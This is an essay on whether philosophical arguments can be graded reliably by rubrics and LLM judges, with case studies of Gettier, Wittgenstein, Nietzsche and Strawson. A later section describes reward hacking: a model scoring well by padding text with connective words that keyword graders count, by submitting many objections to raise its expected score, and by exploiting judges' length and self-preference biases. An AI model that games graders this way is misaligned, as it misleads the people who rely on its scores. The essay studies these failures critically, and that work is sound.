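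A reader who already thinks that freedom means the absence of interference may not find the critic's example odd, so a rater's view of the conclusion can still affect her score for the argument. Cooper and colleagues concede that the intuitions people find compelling often match the conclusions they hold, though they found this a much smaller problem than interpretation. Correctness, which is supposed to be easier to check, divided the raters even more in this case. Cooper gave the critique 0.34 for correctness while the others gave it at least 0.9, presumably because so much of the critique is about what seems intuitive.

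The third disagreement was over the critique of ethnic quotas for residential districts, which appeals to people's right to choose where they live. Cooper gave it an overall score of 0.45, Oesterheld 0.13 and Kastner 0.70. They differed on how far the position already accounted for this objection. One more sentence in the position, such as an admission that the policy restricts people's choices, might have settled this. This supports Cooper and colleagues' view that arguments are easier to grade in context.

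Context can also make grading harder. Another position in the dataset holds that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critic appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for a particular person. The deaf child would otherwise never have existed, so on this view nobody is worse off. Many people find this critique persuasive at first, but philosophers know several arguments against the view, and a rater who takes them into account will give the critique a lower score. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance initial persuasiveness against known objections, but they didn't always agree on how much weight to give each.

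### Do machines grade better one criterion at a time?

Research on automated graders bears on Cooper and colleagues' suggestion that separate dimensions are sometimes easier to judge. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, compared ways of grading texts that experts had already scored. The texts closest to philosophy were 235 argumentative essays by American school students, marked from 1 to 6. In the simplest method, a model read the whole rubric and gave one score. In another, the researchers split the rubric into weighted criteria and sub-criteria.

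Grading with the whole rubric generally worked better than splitting it. On the essays, GPT-4o's average error was 11.9% of the scale with the whole rubric and 15.5% with the split one, while GPT-4.1's was almost the same with both. On a benchmark of responses to harmful requests, splitting the rubric raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5%.

The weights may be part of the problem. Dev and colleagues tuned them on artificial examples written by a model, and they suspect that the tuned weights didn't generalise to real texts. Gunjal and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their best method, which showed the judge all the criteria and asked for one mark, beat adding up separate scores. So listing the criteria seems to help, while combining the scores by a fixed formula may not. Cooper and colleagues' human raters also finish with an overall score that they can adjust.

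Dev and colleagues also had three administrative assistants mark 47 essays each. Their average error was 15.9%, slightly worse than GPT-4.1's, and GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much. This is encouraging for anyone who needs cheap grading, but three people with no special expertise in writing are a weak benchmark, and none of the texts was a philosophy essay.

Automated graders may also change over time. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4's reliability as an essay marker fell from 0.843 to 0.779 over 90 days. A philosophy department that used such a grader could end up marking autumn and spring essays by different standards.

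### What agreement leaves open

The best evidence of consistency in grading philosophical arguments comes from six people who worked together, at least four of whom helped create the dataset. They agreed moderately well when they worked alone, and closely after hours of discussion. A more informative test would have philosophers who have never met the rubric's designers use it without discussion, and measure how well they agree. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

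Some of the agreement also comes from the rubric's rules, such as the one against crediting appeals to authority. Two raters who follow this rule will both give such appeals no credit, even if they think expert opinion is some evidence. Their agreement doesn't show whether the rule belongs in a measure of philosophical quality, which is a question of construct validity.

To answer that question, researchers would need to compare rubric scores with judgments of quality made without the rubric, such as which of two critiques philosophers prefer without being told what to look for. Mahmoud and colleagues made this kind of comparison for medical answers, using language models as the judges, and the two sets of judgments gave opposite results.

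## What philosophical work does the standard miss or mark down?

Raters agree more easily when a rubric gives no credit for expert opinion. But anyone who writes a rule like this also decides which philosophical work will earn nothing, and some of that work may be good.

Philosophical work goes uncredited when no criterion covers it and loses marks when a criterion treats it as a fault. An author would get the same mark if she left out an uncredited idea, even her best one, and a higher mark if she left out a penalized one.

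MoReBench gives no credit for relevant considerations that its criteria omit, and the benchmark by Kierans and colleagues penalises correct conclusions that its reference omits.

### Authority, tone and insight

In Cooper and colleagues' rubric for critiques, appeals to authority "should not contribute to strength", but they don't count as dead weight either. If a critic makes a good objection and adds that Kant made it too, the mention of Kant doesn't affect the score.

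Remarks about tone fare worse. "Content that is purely about tone is usually dead weight", and dead weight lowers the overall score.

Insight earns a little credit. In the rubric's examples, insight and good writing raise a middling critique's score only "from say 0.5 to 0.6", while faults halve the score of a perfect refutation. These numbers are illustrations, not limits, but they suggest that faults can lower a score about five times as much as insight and style can raise it. A critique that poses no real problem for the position gets 0, however interesting it is.

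Using the scores as training rewards can discourage work that the standard doesn't credit, even if no criterion penalises it. If a model has room for one more paragraph, a second sound objection would raise its score more than a useful new concept, which would add little or nothing. After enough training, such concepts would presumably become rarer.

Four well-known texts show how the criteria apply. Each attacks a view, so a rater could treat the view as the position and the text as the critique. Actual scores would need raters, but it is usually clear whether each criterion would raise or lower a text's score.

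### Gettier's three pages

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Edmund Gettier (1963) attacked a definition of knowledge under which a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. He first assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, and that if they are justified in believing one thing and deduce another from it, they are justified in believing the second too.

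In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

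The paper does well on almost every item:

- Centrality: the definition claims that its three conditions are sufficient for knowledge, so it fails if Gettier is right, even if all three are still necessary.
- Strength: readers have to agree that Smith doesn't know, and Gettier gives them a reason. Smith's belief is true because of the coins in his own pocket, while his evidence concerns the coins in Jones's.
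- Correctness and clarity: Gettier states his assumptions and labels his propositions with letters, so a rater can check each step.
- Dead weight and single issue: the paper is about three pages long, and all of it concerns whether the conditions are sufficient.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that almost all epistemologists think Gettier refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but a rater couldn't cite that agreement as a reason under the rubric.

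Gettier might lose marks under the rule that raters should somewhat reduce a critique's strength if a minor and obvious change to the position would avoid it. Somebody could add a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a false one, as Smith's does in both of Gettier's cases. An example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara suggests that this isn't enough. A thirsty traveller sees a mirage, believes there is water ahead, and finds water there under a rock. He arguably hasn't inferred his belief from a false one, yet it is true only by luck. A rater in 1963 who thought the fourth condition worked might have marked Gettier down for missing it.

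Even a perfect score would reflect only part of what Gettier achieved. After he refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, epistemologists began to ask again what knowledge is, and proposed many repairs and replacements. They did so because the definition mattered. The rubric has no item for how much a position matters, so an equally neat refutation of a trivial definition could get the same score.

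### Wittgenstein on games

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) consists largely of short numbered remarks, many of them questions or replies to an imaginary critic. This critic complains that Wittgenstein describes many activities involving language but never says what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this and asks the reader to consider games. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Patience has only one player. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing, but has little else in common with chess. Wittgenstein tells the reader, "don't think, but look!" He thinks we shouldn't insist that there must be a common feature.

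We find overlapping similarities, like those of build, eye colour and gait among members of a family. Wittgenstein calls them family resemblances. He also compares a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, though none runs its whole length.

His remarks contain an argument that is easy to reconstruct:

1. If every general word applied to things because of a feature they all share, all games would share such a feature.
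2. Games do not all share such a feature.
3. Therefore, not every general word applies to things because of a feature they all share.

This argument is valid, and it is fully central as a critique of the view that every general word stands for a common feature. Its strength depends on line 2, which Wittgenstein supports with a handful of examples. The philosopher Bernard Suits later proposed that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Ring-a-ring-a-roses looks like a problem for this definition, but if it is right, line 2 is false and the critique loses most of its strength.

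But the concept of family resemblance would survive. Wittgenstein also applies it to kinds of number, and someone else might use it to ask whether the great works of philosophy form a family, with no one feature in common. The rubric gives credit for supplying a concept that people can use elsewhere only through its small allowance for insight.

The remarks could also lose marks for clarity. McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, complains that Wittgenstein introduces the idea rather casually and with very little explanation. *Family resemblances and criteria*, an article in the journal *Synthese*, disputes the usual reading, that games form a family because they resemble one another. In a real family like the Churchills, people resemble one another because they are related, and a son who looks like nobody else is still a Churchill. If raters can't tell whether Wittgenstein took resemblance to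 be the cause or the result of being a family, they should lower the clarity score, and perhaps the strength score as well.

The rubric penalizes the vagueness of Wittgenstein's remarks only when they are the critique. If they were the position being critiqued, the vagueness would help him, because the rubric protects loosely written positions.

Wittgenstein might reply that vagueness is often harmless. "Stand roughly there" can be a good instruction, and marking the spot with chalk wouldn't improve it. Cooper and colleagues partly agree, because they ask only whether a critique is precise enough for practical purposes.

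He also compares defining a vague concept to drawing a sharp copy of a blurred picture. If the colours merge without any outline, a circle or a heart would be as good a copy as a rectangle, and he thinks the same problem arises when we look for definitions in ethics and aesthetics. He was writing about concepts, but turning a loosely written passage into numbered premises involves a similar choice.

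### Nietzsche's history of good and evil

Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) is a history of moral ideas, including guilt, conscience and responsibility. In the preface, he recalls first looking for the origin of evil. He says his training in history and philology soon led him to ask instead how people came to invent the labels "good" and "evil", and what such judgments are themselves worth (Standard Ebooks translation).

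Nietzsche thinks that aristocrats first used the word "good" for themselves, and that the contrast between selfish and unselfish took hold of people's consciences only as aristocratic values declined. Other historians of morality, including his friend Paul Rée, had assumed that people first used the word for unselfish acts.

The book fits the rubric reasonably well as a critique of Rée's history, because it attacks a central claim and its strength depends on the evidence. If Nietzsche's own history is wrong, he rightly loses marks for correctness. He plainly meant many of his historical claims, though admirers of the book sometimes treat them as beside the point.

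Now suppose the position is that we ought to help others, even when we have to give something up to do it. That is closer to what Nietzsche cared about, but the book would score badly. Raters should read a position "somewhat literally, with minimal interpretation", and this one doesn't include a claim about where the belief came from. The book's history of the belief would therefore have a centrality close to zero. A logic teacher would also object that rejecting a belief because of its origin is a well-known fallacy.

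A defender can reconstruct the book so that it does better:

1. We hold our moral beliefs because of a historical process that would have produced them whether or not they were true.
2. If we hold a belief only because of such a process, we are not justified in holding it.
3. Therefore, we are not justified in holding our moral beliefs, unless something else supports them.

This is a serious argument, and philosophers debate similar ones about evolution. It attacks our reasons for the position, so its centrality is much higher. But it is about whether our moral beliefs are justified, while Nietzsche asks what our moral values are worth. Whether a belief is justified doesn't settle whether living by it does good or harm. The reconstruction leaves out his new question, which may be the most important thing in the book.

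In the First Essay, Nietzsche writes that the equation of "moral" with "unselfish" now rules Europe with the intensity of "an obsession and brain disease". The rule about tone doesn't apply here, because it covers a critic's comments on the position's tone, not the critic's own tone. Raters also ignore how forcefully a critic makes a point when they score strength. They would probably treat the insult as an exaggerated claim or as padding.

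The rule is harder on people who write about Nietzsche. A critic might remark that the book works partly by mocking selflessness so that we lose our respect for it. That may be true and may help us understand the book, but a rater could count the remark as adding nothing unless the critic says what is wrong with the book as a result.

Concepts also take time to become clear. Nietzsche had already written about the separate origins of good and evil among nobles and among slaves in *Human, All Too Human*. In *On the Genealogy of Morality*, he calls those earlier attempts inept and says he was "still lacking my own language for my own things". A rater would have been right to give the *Genealogy* a higher mark for clarity than the earlier book. But a philosopher, or a model in training, who gave up every line of thought that scored badly at first would never develop those thoughts into a clearer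 work.

### Strawson's commonplaces

P. F. Strawson was one of the leading analytic philosophers of his generation, so a grader can't excuse low marks for *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) by saying he belonged to another tradition. The paper is about determinism, roughly the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including what we do. Strawson calls people pessimists if they think determinism would make blame and punishment unjustified, and optimists if they think these practices would still be justified because they usefully regulate behaviour.

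Strawson begins with what he calls commonplaces, in language he says will be "quite unscientific and imprecise". If somebody treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent him only for the contempt. Strawson uses the term "reactive attitudes" for our responses to the good or ill will that other people show us, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings.

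We drop our resentment when we learn that the man slipped. With a small child or somebody severely deluded, we tend to suspend the reactive attitudes more generally, and think about how to train, treat or manage the person. Strawson calls this the objective attitude. If it is your only attitude to somebody, you can fight or negotiate with him, but you can't quarrel or reason with him.

He argues against the pessimists roughly as follows. We sometimes take the objective attitude to people because they are incapable of ordinary relationships, and sometimes for relief, for reasons of policy or out of curiosity. Our reason is never that we think their behaviour is determined in a sense in which everyone's might be. Nor could determinism imply that everyone is abnormal. Giving up the reactive attitudes is "practically inconceivable" for us. And if we could choose whether to give them up, the rational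 choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true.

A rater would have trouble scoring the strength of Strawson's central argument, because philosophers disagree about which part of it supports the conclusion. According to the abstract of Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, the argument has received surprisingly little attention. Some interpreters think it relies on our psychological limits, in that we can't give up the reactive attitudes, just as we can't remember everything we hear. The pessimist can easily reply that being unable to stop doing something doesn't justify it. Others find a conceptual point, that nobody can support or question a whole practice using notions the practice itself creates. If true, that would be a stronger objection to the pessimist.

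McGeer (2014) identifies three strands of supporting argument in Strawson's paper. One is consequentialist, which is surprising because Strawson complains that optimists talk only about social usefulness. The Open University warns its students that "The argument is quite elusive". The paper would therefore lose marks for clarity, even though most of its sentences are easy to understand.

The rule that obvious points are "priced in" and add no strength raises a more serious problem. Strawson repeats things every pessimist knows, such as that people resent contempt more than clumsiness, because they are, he writes, "easy to forget when we are engaged in philosophy". Wittgenstein similarly describes the philosopher's work as "assembling reminders for a particular purpose". People can be reminded only of what they already know, so a strict rater would give a reminder no credit. A more generous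 rater could give it credit because the pessimist knew the fact but hadn't seen that it mattered.

Strawson also argues that the two sides share a mistake. Both want to justify our whole practice of holding people responsible from outside, the optimist by its usefulness and the pessimist by a special kind of freedom, and so both "over-intellectualize the facts". Each critique in the dataset targets one position. A rater could score Strawson's criticisms of the pessimists and of the optimists separately, but neither score would reflect that he had found an assumption they share.

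Some parts of the paper would score well, such as its argument about children. Children become responsible for what they do gradually, but a piece of behaviour is either determined or it isn't. So when we come to hold a child responsible, we can't be recognising that her behaviour has stopped being determined. A rater would have little difficulty with this argument, because its steps are explicit and the objection is clear.

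But philosophers have made the most use of a different part of the paper, the concept of reactive attitudes, which is Strawson's main legacy according to Hieronymi's abstract. Emilsson writes in *Minimal Optimism* (2024) that Strawson's paper "reoriented" how moral philosophers think about responsibility. Influence doesn't prove quality, and Alvarez, in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'*, thinks that some of the paper's influence has come from misreading it. Still, the concept of reactive attitudes is useful even to philosophers who reject the central argument, and under the rubric it counts only as insight.

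### Interpretation, systems and ways of seeing

Other good work, such as interpretation, has even less to do with refuting a position. A critic gets no marks for working out what a difficult text means unless a successful objection follows. Yet the raters themselves had to interpret *On pragmatist critiques of self-locating beliefs*, a blog post about how people should reason about their own place in the world. They debated whether it concluded only that such questions still matter to a pragmatist, or also that pragmatism is compelling, even though Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote the post, was one of the raters. A critique of the post's pragmatist assumption is far more central on the second reading.

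The standard could also undervalue system-building. The analytic philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as ours. His main reason was that this one hypothesis helps explain possibility, the contents of our thoughts, what properties are, and much else. A reconstruction of his argument could have just two premises: the hypothesis explains more than its rivals with fewer drawbacks, and this is a reason to accept it. But most of Lewis's work went into supporting the first premise, which takes a book. A rater could assess objections to his treatment of each topic separately, but the rubric has no item for how well the treatments fit together.

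Philosophers may also try to change how a reader sees a case without telling her anything new. In the rubric's example, a position includes the claim that only 10% of people have some property, "which isn't many". A critic who just replies that 10% is quite a lot should get a low score, which seems fair. But suppose she replies that 10% means three children in every class of thirty. The arithmetic is obvious, so a strict rater might assume the position already accounts for it, though some readers would change their minds. Wittgenstein describes the aim of one of his examples this way: "I have changed his way of looking at things." Cora Diamond and others have questioned more generally whether argument is the right measure of such work.

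The table lists six kinds of work at risk under Cooper and colleagues' rubric.

| Kind of work | Example | What earns credit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a new question | What are our moral values worth? | Any damage to an existing answer | Uncredited |
| Forming a concept | Family resemblance, reactive attitudes | A little, as insight | Uncredited, and penalised while the concept is still unclear |
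| Redescribing a practice | Strawson on blame | True claims, under correctness | Uncredited if raters find it obvious |
| Interpreting a text | Finding the argument in Strawson | An objection that follows from the reading | Uncredited |
| Building a system | Lewis on possible worlds | Each objection or reply separately | Uncredited |
| Changing how a reader sees a case | Three children in every class | Whatever strength the rater feels | Depends on the rater |

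Most of these losses are of credit. Penalties are less common, and they mainly come from the rules about clarity and dead weight.

### What defenders of the rubric can say

A defender of the standard can reply that someone can usually turn such work into explicit arguments later. This is true of Wittgenstein's games and Strawson's growing child, where the reconstruction keeps nearly everything that mattered to the argument. The reply is less convincing for Nietzsche, because the reconstruction answers a different question. Interpreters have reconstructed Strawson's central argument in several ways, and a grader would have to choose one reconstruction before scoring the argument.

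Reconstruction also comes after someone has developed the concepts an argument uses. Because Strawson described and named the reactive attitudes, a philosopher today can write in one clear line that determinism gives us no reason to abandon them. Her version might well score higher than his, and it would deserve to on clarity, but someone who saw only the scores would wrongly think she had done the harder part.

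A second reply is that Cooper and colleagues wrote their rubric for short critiques and never claimed that it could grade a whole essay or book. This answers much of the complaint about Nietzsche and Lewis. Teachers who grade essays do look for more; Harrell, for example, asks for an original thesis. But Strawson and Wittgenstein were criticising other people's views, and the critique rubric still gives no credit for some of what their criticism achieved. The more general rubrics for LLM judges don't specifically credit it either, although a new concept might help to earn Kim and Khashabi's points for depth.

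Perhaps the best reply is that the rubric works as a filter. An editor who receives a thousand AI-written critiques needs to discard those that misread their target, rest on a falsehood or say nothing. She can then look for original ideas in the rest herself. A critique that does something the rubric doesn't credit, such as introducing a new concept, will still get through if it also contains a competent objection.

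The reply fails for work that the rubric penalises or that offers no objection. Neither an unclear early version of a good idea nor a reminder that the rater finds obvious would pass. The reply also fails if the editor has time for only the ten highest-scoring critiques, because she is then using the rubric to rank them. A critique with a new concept and a fairly good objection would lose its place to one with a slightly better objection and no new ideas.

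## Can a text score well without being good philosophy?

The editor's ten highest-scoring critiques might also include some that don't deserve their places, because a text can have every feature a rubric rewards and still be poor philosophy.

Teachers give marks for answering objections because students who do so have usually thought harder about their thesis. But once students know that a paragraph of objections earns marks, they will write one whether or not they have thought harder, so the paragraph becomes weaker evidence of careful thought. The same can happen when a model trains on rubric scores. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *RubricArmor* (2026) describes as raising an imperfect measure of quality while lowering the quality itself.

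### A sound argument that nobody needs

Suppose a model hands in this argument about promises:

1. If an act wrongs somebody, there is a reason not to do it.
2. Breaking a promise without a good excuse wrongs the person who received the promise.
3. Therefore, there is a reason not to break a promise without a good excuse.

The model's text then includes the objection that a driver who misses a lunch date because she is taking an injured stranger to hospital does nothing wrong. The reply is that she has a good excuse, so the argument doesn't apply to her.

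The argument is valid, its premises are hard to deny, and its terms are clear enough. But hardly anyone doubts the conclusion, and the second premise already contains most of it. The objection doesn't test the argument either, because anyone who had read the second premise would know not to make it. A better essay might have asked why it is wrong to break a promise made to a dying man when nobody else heard it.

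Under Kim and Khashabi's prompt for an LLM judge, the argument about promises would lose few marks, except perhaps for depth. Harrell would mark it down for lacking an original thesis. Saying what everyone accepts is less likely to earn a high score under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, because a critique scores well only if it damages a position, which uncontroversial claims usually don't do.

### Counting the word "however"

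Some automated graders check for little more than vocabulary. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate written criteria into short computer programs. A program takes about a hundredth of a second per comparison, while an LLM judge takes 1.7 seconds, and anyone can inspect the program's rules. The criteria for arguments were fourteen qualities from Wachsmuth's taxonomy, including cogency.

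One of the programs that GPT-5.5 wrote is supposed to measure how well an argument deals with objections. It searches the text for expressions such as "however", "but", "although" and "critics". If it finds two, it awards three points out of ten and records that the argument anticipates multiple objections. It then searches for a second list of expressions, meant to signal a reply, and awards two more points if it finds two of those. "However" and "but" are on both lists, so a text that uses each word once gets five points even if it contains no objections or replies.

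The program also matches strings of letters even when they are inside longer words. "Although" counts as two objections because it contains "though". In the program for cogency, "reason" counts as two signs of a premise and one sign of a conclusion because it contains "as" and "so".

Another program measures whether the premises are acceptable, partly by checking for balanced language. It adds points for cautious words such as "may" and "often", and deducts points for "all", "always" and "never". The premise "All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" would lose points for "all", though the argument is valid only because of that word. Henselmans and colleagues found the opposite pattern with LLM judges, which gave lower scores to defences that contained more words like "might".

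Dhole and colleagues tested the programs on 94 pairs of arguments, counting how often each one chose the argument that people had preferred. The table gives selected results.

| Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without a rubric | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B, answering yes or no on each written criterion | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B, scoring each written criterion from 1 to 10 | 90% |
| Program by GPT-5.5 | 81% |
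| Program by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with text-analysis tools | 91% |

The difference between 81% and 76% is only about five pairs, and the written criteria did much better with another judge and a finer scale. Still, programs this crude did remarkably well to reach 81%, probably because people who argue well also tend to write "because" and "however". The arguments come from a dataset published in 2017, so the people who wrote them weren't writing for these programs.

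Dhole and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the programs' scores could learn to trigger the checks without doing what the checks are meant to detect. The programs were also much worse at judging medical answers, where none picked the preferred answer more than 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Connecting words are presumably a poor guide to whether medical advice is right, and they are also a poor guide to whether a philosophical premise is true.

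### Right by accident

Human graders don't count connecting words, but they can give a text too much credit in other ways. For example, they may credit a model for understanding a correct point that it made "by accident", which Cooper and colleagues say sometimes happens. A vague critique may also remind a grader of a good objection they already know, and the grader has to decide whether the critique actually contains it.

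Whether a model understood its own objection matters a great deal to anyone who uses the score to measure philosophical ability, because a model that misunderstood the objection probably couldn't defend it against a reply. It may not matter to an editor who is collecting objections. Cooper and colleagues suggest using positions that require more detailed critiques. Raters can easily read a simple point into a sloppy text, but they are less likely to find a sophisticated argument that the author didn't make.

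A model can also raise its expected score by making many objections, because failed ones don't lower the product of strength and centrality. Suppose a model can produce objections that each have an independent 10% chance of refuting a position, but can't identify which ones work. If it submits one objection, its expected score is about 0.1. If it submits ten, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The rubric suggests that a perfect refutation in an error-filled text might still get 0.5 overall, so the expected score rises to about 0.33, more than triple, though the model is no better at philosophy. A strict rater might give a list containing a successful refutation much less than 0.5, but the incentive would disappear only if she gave it less than about 0.15.

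Familiar phrasing can mislead a grader too. When Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to the failed critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia, it explained that the critique had found "a well-known fallacy". Many attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is" have an "ought" hidden in a premise, so the same objection would often be right, but it was wrong here. The three human raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05.

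Even a judge that agrees with the experts may be relying on style. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques they wrote themselves, in a distinct style, are almost always strong. They suspect that a judge could do well on the dataset just by using this pattern. Their raters weren't shown where a critique came from but could often tell that a language model had written it, so style may have affected the human scores too. The later test with rewritten critiques suggests that a judge trained on the ratings learned more than style, but it doesn't show that style has no effect on the score.

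### What LLM judges favour

A judge that prefers longer answers may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates these explanations by testing judges on 50 pairs, each made up of an answer and a longer version with no new facts. A judge that assessed only quality should have called these pairs ties or slightly preferred the original. Three of the judges could recognise missing content, preferring a complete answer to a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, but they also favoured the padded version.

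Judges may also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines judges that score medical answers with a rubric. One small model, Gemma-4B, overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or related models. The bias was lower for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. If philosophy is similar, a judge would favour its own essays least on validity and most on plausibility or insight, which are harder to check. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies self-preference in open-ended tasks and tries to reduce it by changing the responses' style and the data used in later training.

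Two personal experiments, both anecdotal, suggest how this might affect essays and papers. In one, described in Wondering About AI's *I ran over 1,000 API calls to find out how ChatGPT grades*, a parent took a mediocre school essay and had a model add phrases from the rubric, words such as "ergo" and "notwithstanding", and a fake Stanford study. Three of the four OpenAI models tested gave the altered essay 10 out of 10, and the fourth raised its score by more than 1.5 points. A stricter rubric lowered the honest version's score from 8.40 to 6.15 but didn't lower the altered version's, so the reward for cheating grew. The experiment used only one essay, which wasn't about philosophy, and two of the four models were already old.

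Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish* describes an academic, Maynard, who spent three days editing a paper that Claude Fable 5 had written from his earlier work. He kept nearly all the ideas and changed the prose. Fable 5, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then compared anonymised copies of the two versions, and all preferred Fable's. Fable praised its compression and the punchy line at the end of each paragraph, which Maynard thought made the paper worse. He was judging his own prose, so the models may have been right. But if a journal used models like these to choose between submissions, authors would soon learn to write those punchy lines.

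### Does it matter who wrote it?

If a text can look better than it is, a reader may want evidence from outside the text. In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions partly for this reason. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, on Daily Nous, quotes his argument at length.

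Schwitzgebel agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and often can't judge the details of an argument outside their own specialty, so they need some indication of how good the evidence in a text is likely to be. Expert authorship is some reason to think a text's view deserves attention, and Schwitzgebel says this would hold even if a language model had produced exactly the same words. Publication in a good journal is another reason, because it shows that several experts judged the paper worthy.

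He adds that experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. An expert who reads a model's draft and agrees with it will accept approximate words she would never have chosen, so he doesn't think her approval of a generated text is as good as her having written it. He isn't calling for philosophers to avoid language models altogether.

An obvious reply is that blind grading exists to exclude this kind of evidence. A famous name can make a weak paper look stronger, and an unknown author's good paper may never get a fair reading. Markers respond to even less relevant things. Matthew Braham, replying to the Daily Nous post, reported that he had been lenient towards neat handwriting and harsh towards scrawl while marking 49 ethics exam scripts.

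This is a good reason to hide names, but blind grading doesn't hide everything about authorship. An examiner marking anonymous scripts doesn't know which student wrote each one, but she knows that a student wrote it without help, because an invigilator was watching the exam room. So she can treat a well-chosen objection as a sign that the student understood the material. If half the scripts came from a model trained on her marking scheme, the same objection would be weaker evidence of understanding, and with the scripts anonymous, she couldn't tell when to discount it.

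The reply is stronger if the grader only wants to know whether the argument on the page is good. If she could judge that perfectly, knowing who wrote it would tell her nothing more. Schwitzgebel's argument depends on readers being unable to judge arguments perfectly, and on his claim that human experts think better than language models. That claim may stop being true, and then knowing that a model wrote a text could become a reason to read it.

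Evidence about authorship is also easy to fake. Eli Alshanetsky objects that without a public way to verify who wrote a paper, a rule requiring human authors would rely on honesty pledges and editors' hunches. Dale Miller points out that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the paper. The journal's referees can't use that evidence, because they judge the paper before it is published.

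Referees may not need to know who wrote a paper if its faults are easy to see. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, the philosopher Daniel Greco says that he has never met a submission that seemed both good and AI-written. The ones he suspects "go on for pages saying very little" or have other serious faults, so he can recommend rejection without mentioning AI. This is some evidence that expert readers notice when competent-looking writing says little. But he might have refereed a good AI-written paper without suspecting it.

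### Would a better rubric help?

A better judge helps. With the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the leading models rejected as many as 75% of newly credited criteria in science, a higher share than in medicine. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and didn't rise during training. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. In philosophy, that might mean giving full credit for an objection without a reply.

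But a judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. This happened even with the stronger judge: the leading models preferred the untrained model's answers when they judged without the rubric. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the share of criteria met by including something rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in this experiment, while overall quality fell by 1.02 points. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) report a similar pattern within rubrics, where some sub-scores fall as the total rises.

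Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* randomly ignores some of the criteria at each training step. This should make a simple template less effective, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric never had. *RubricArmor* checks the rubric for defects before training starts. Xia and colleagues make responses compete on each dimension separately, so that a model can't easily trade one quality for another. They also try to recover missing dimensions from overall preferences between responses. In philosophy, recovering them this way requires somebody who can already tell which of two essays is better without a list of reasons.

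Better rubrics and judges can remove much of this kind of cheating, though how much depends on the criterion. Nobody can fake validity to a competent logician, because an argument that passes her check is valid. A fake objections paragraph can easily fool a judge that looks for "however", but it is harder to get past one that checks whether the objection is the strongest available.

They do less about the argument on promises, which meets the criteria honestly but is still not worth reading. A rubric could require an original and important thesis, as some teachers do, but a model can produce a thesis that nobody has defended because nobody had a reason to, and then assert that it matters. To rule that out, the rubric would have to define importance, and writers could then aim at any precise definition. Leaving importance to the grader's judgment would give them less to aim at, but the rubric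 would then do little to make graders agree.

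## Do philosophers apply a different standard when they judge without a rubric?

If a rubric only lists checks that philosophers already make, such as examining the premises and thinking of counterexamples, they should judge much the same without it. But if written criteria lead graders to ignore qualities they would otherwise reward, philosophers should pick different work when they judge without a rubric. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by having the same philosophers grade the same texts with and without a rubric. The indirect evidence comes from prizes, interviews and journals.

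### Ideas against rigour

The judges of the 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy worked from four short questions, which Cotton-Barratt published in advance. They asked whether an entry tackled an important part of the subject, whether it contained good analysis or valuable new ideas, whether its writing was clear, succinct and "epistemically appropriate" (presumably no more confident than it should be), and whether they would be excited to see others build on it. Because either good analysis or valuable new ideas would satisfy the second question, an essay could win on its ideas. Cooper and colleagues' rubric for critiques has no item for importance or for what others could build on.

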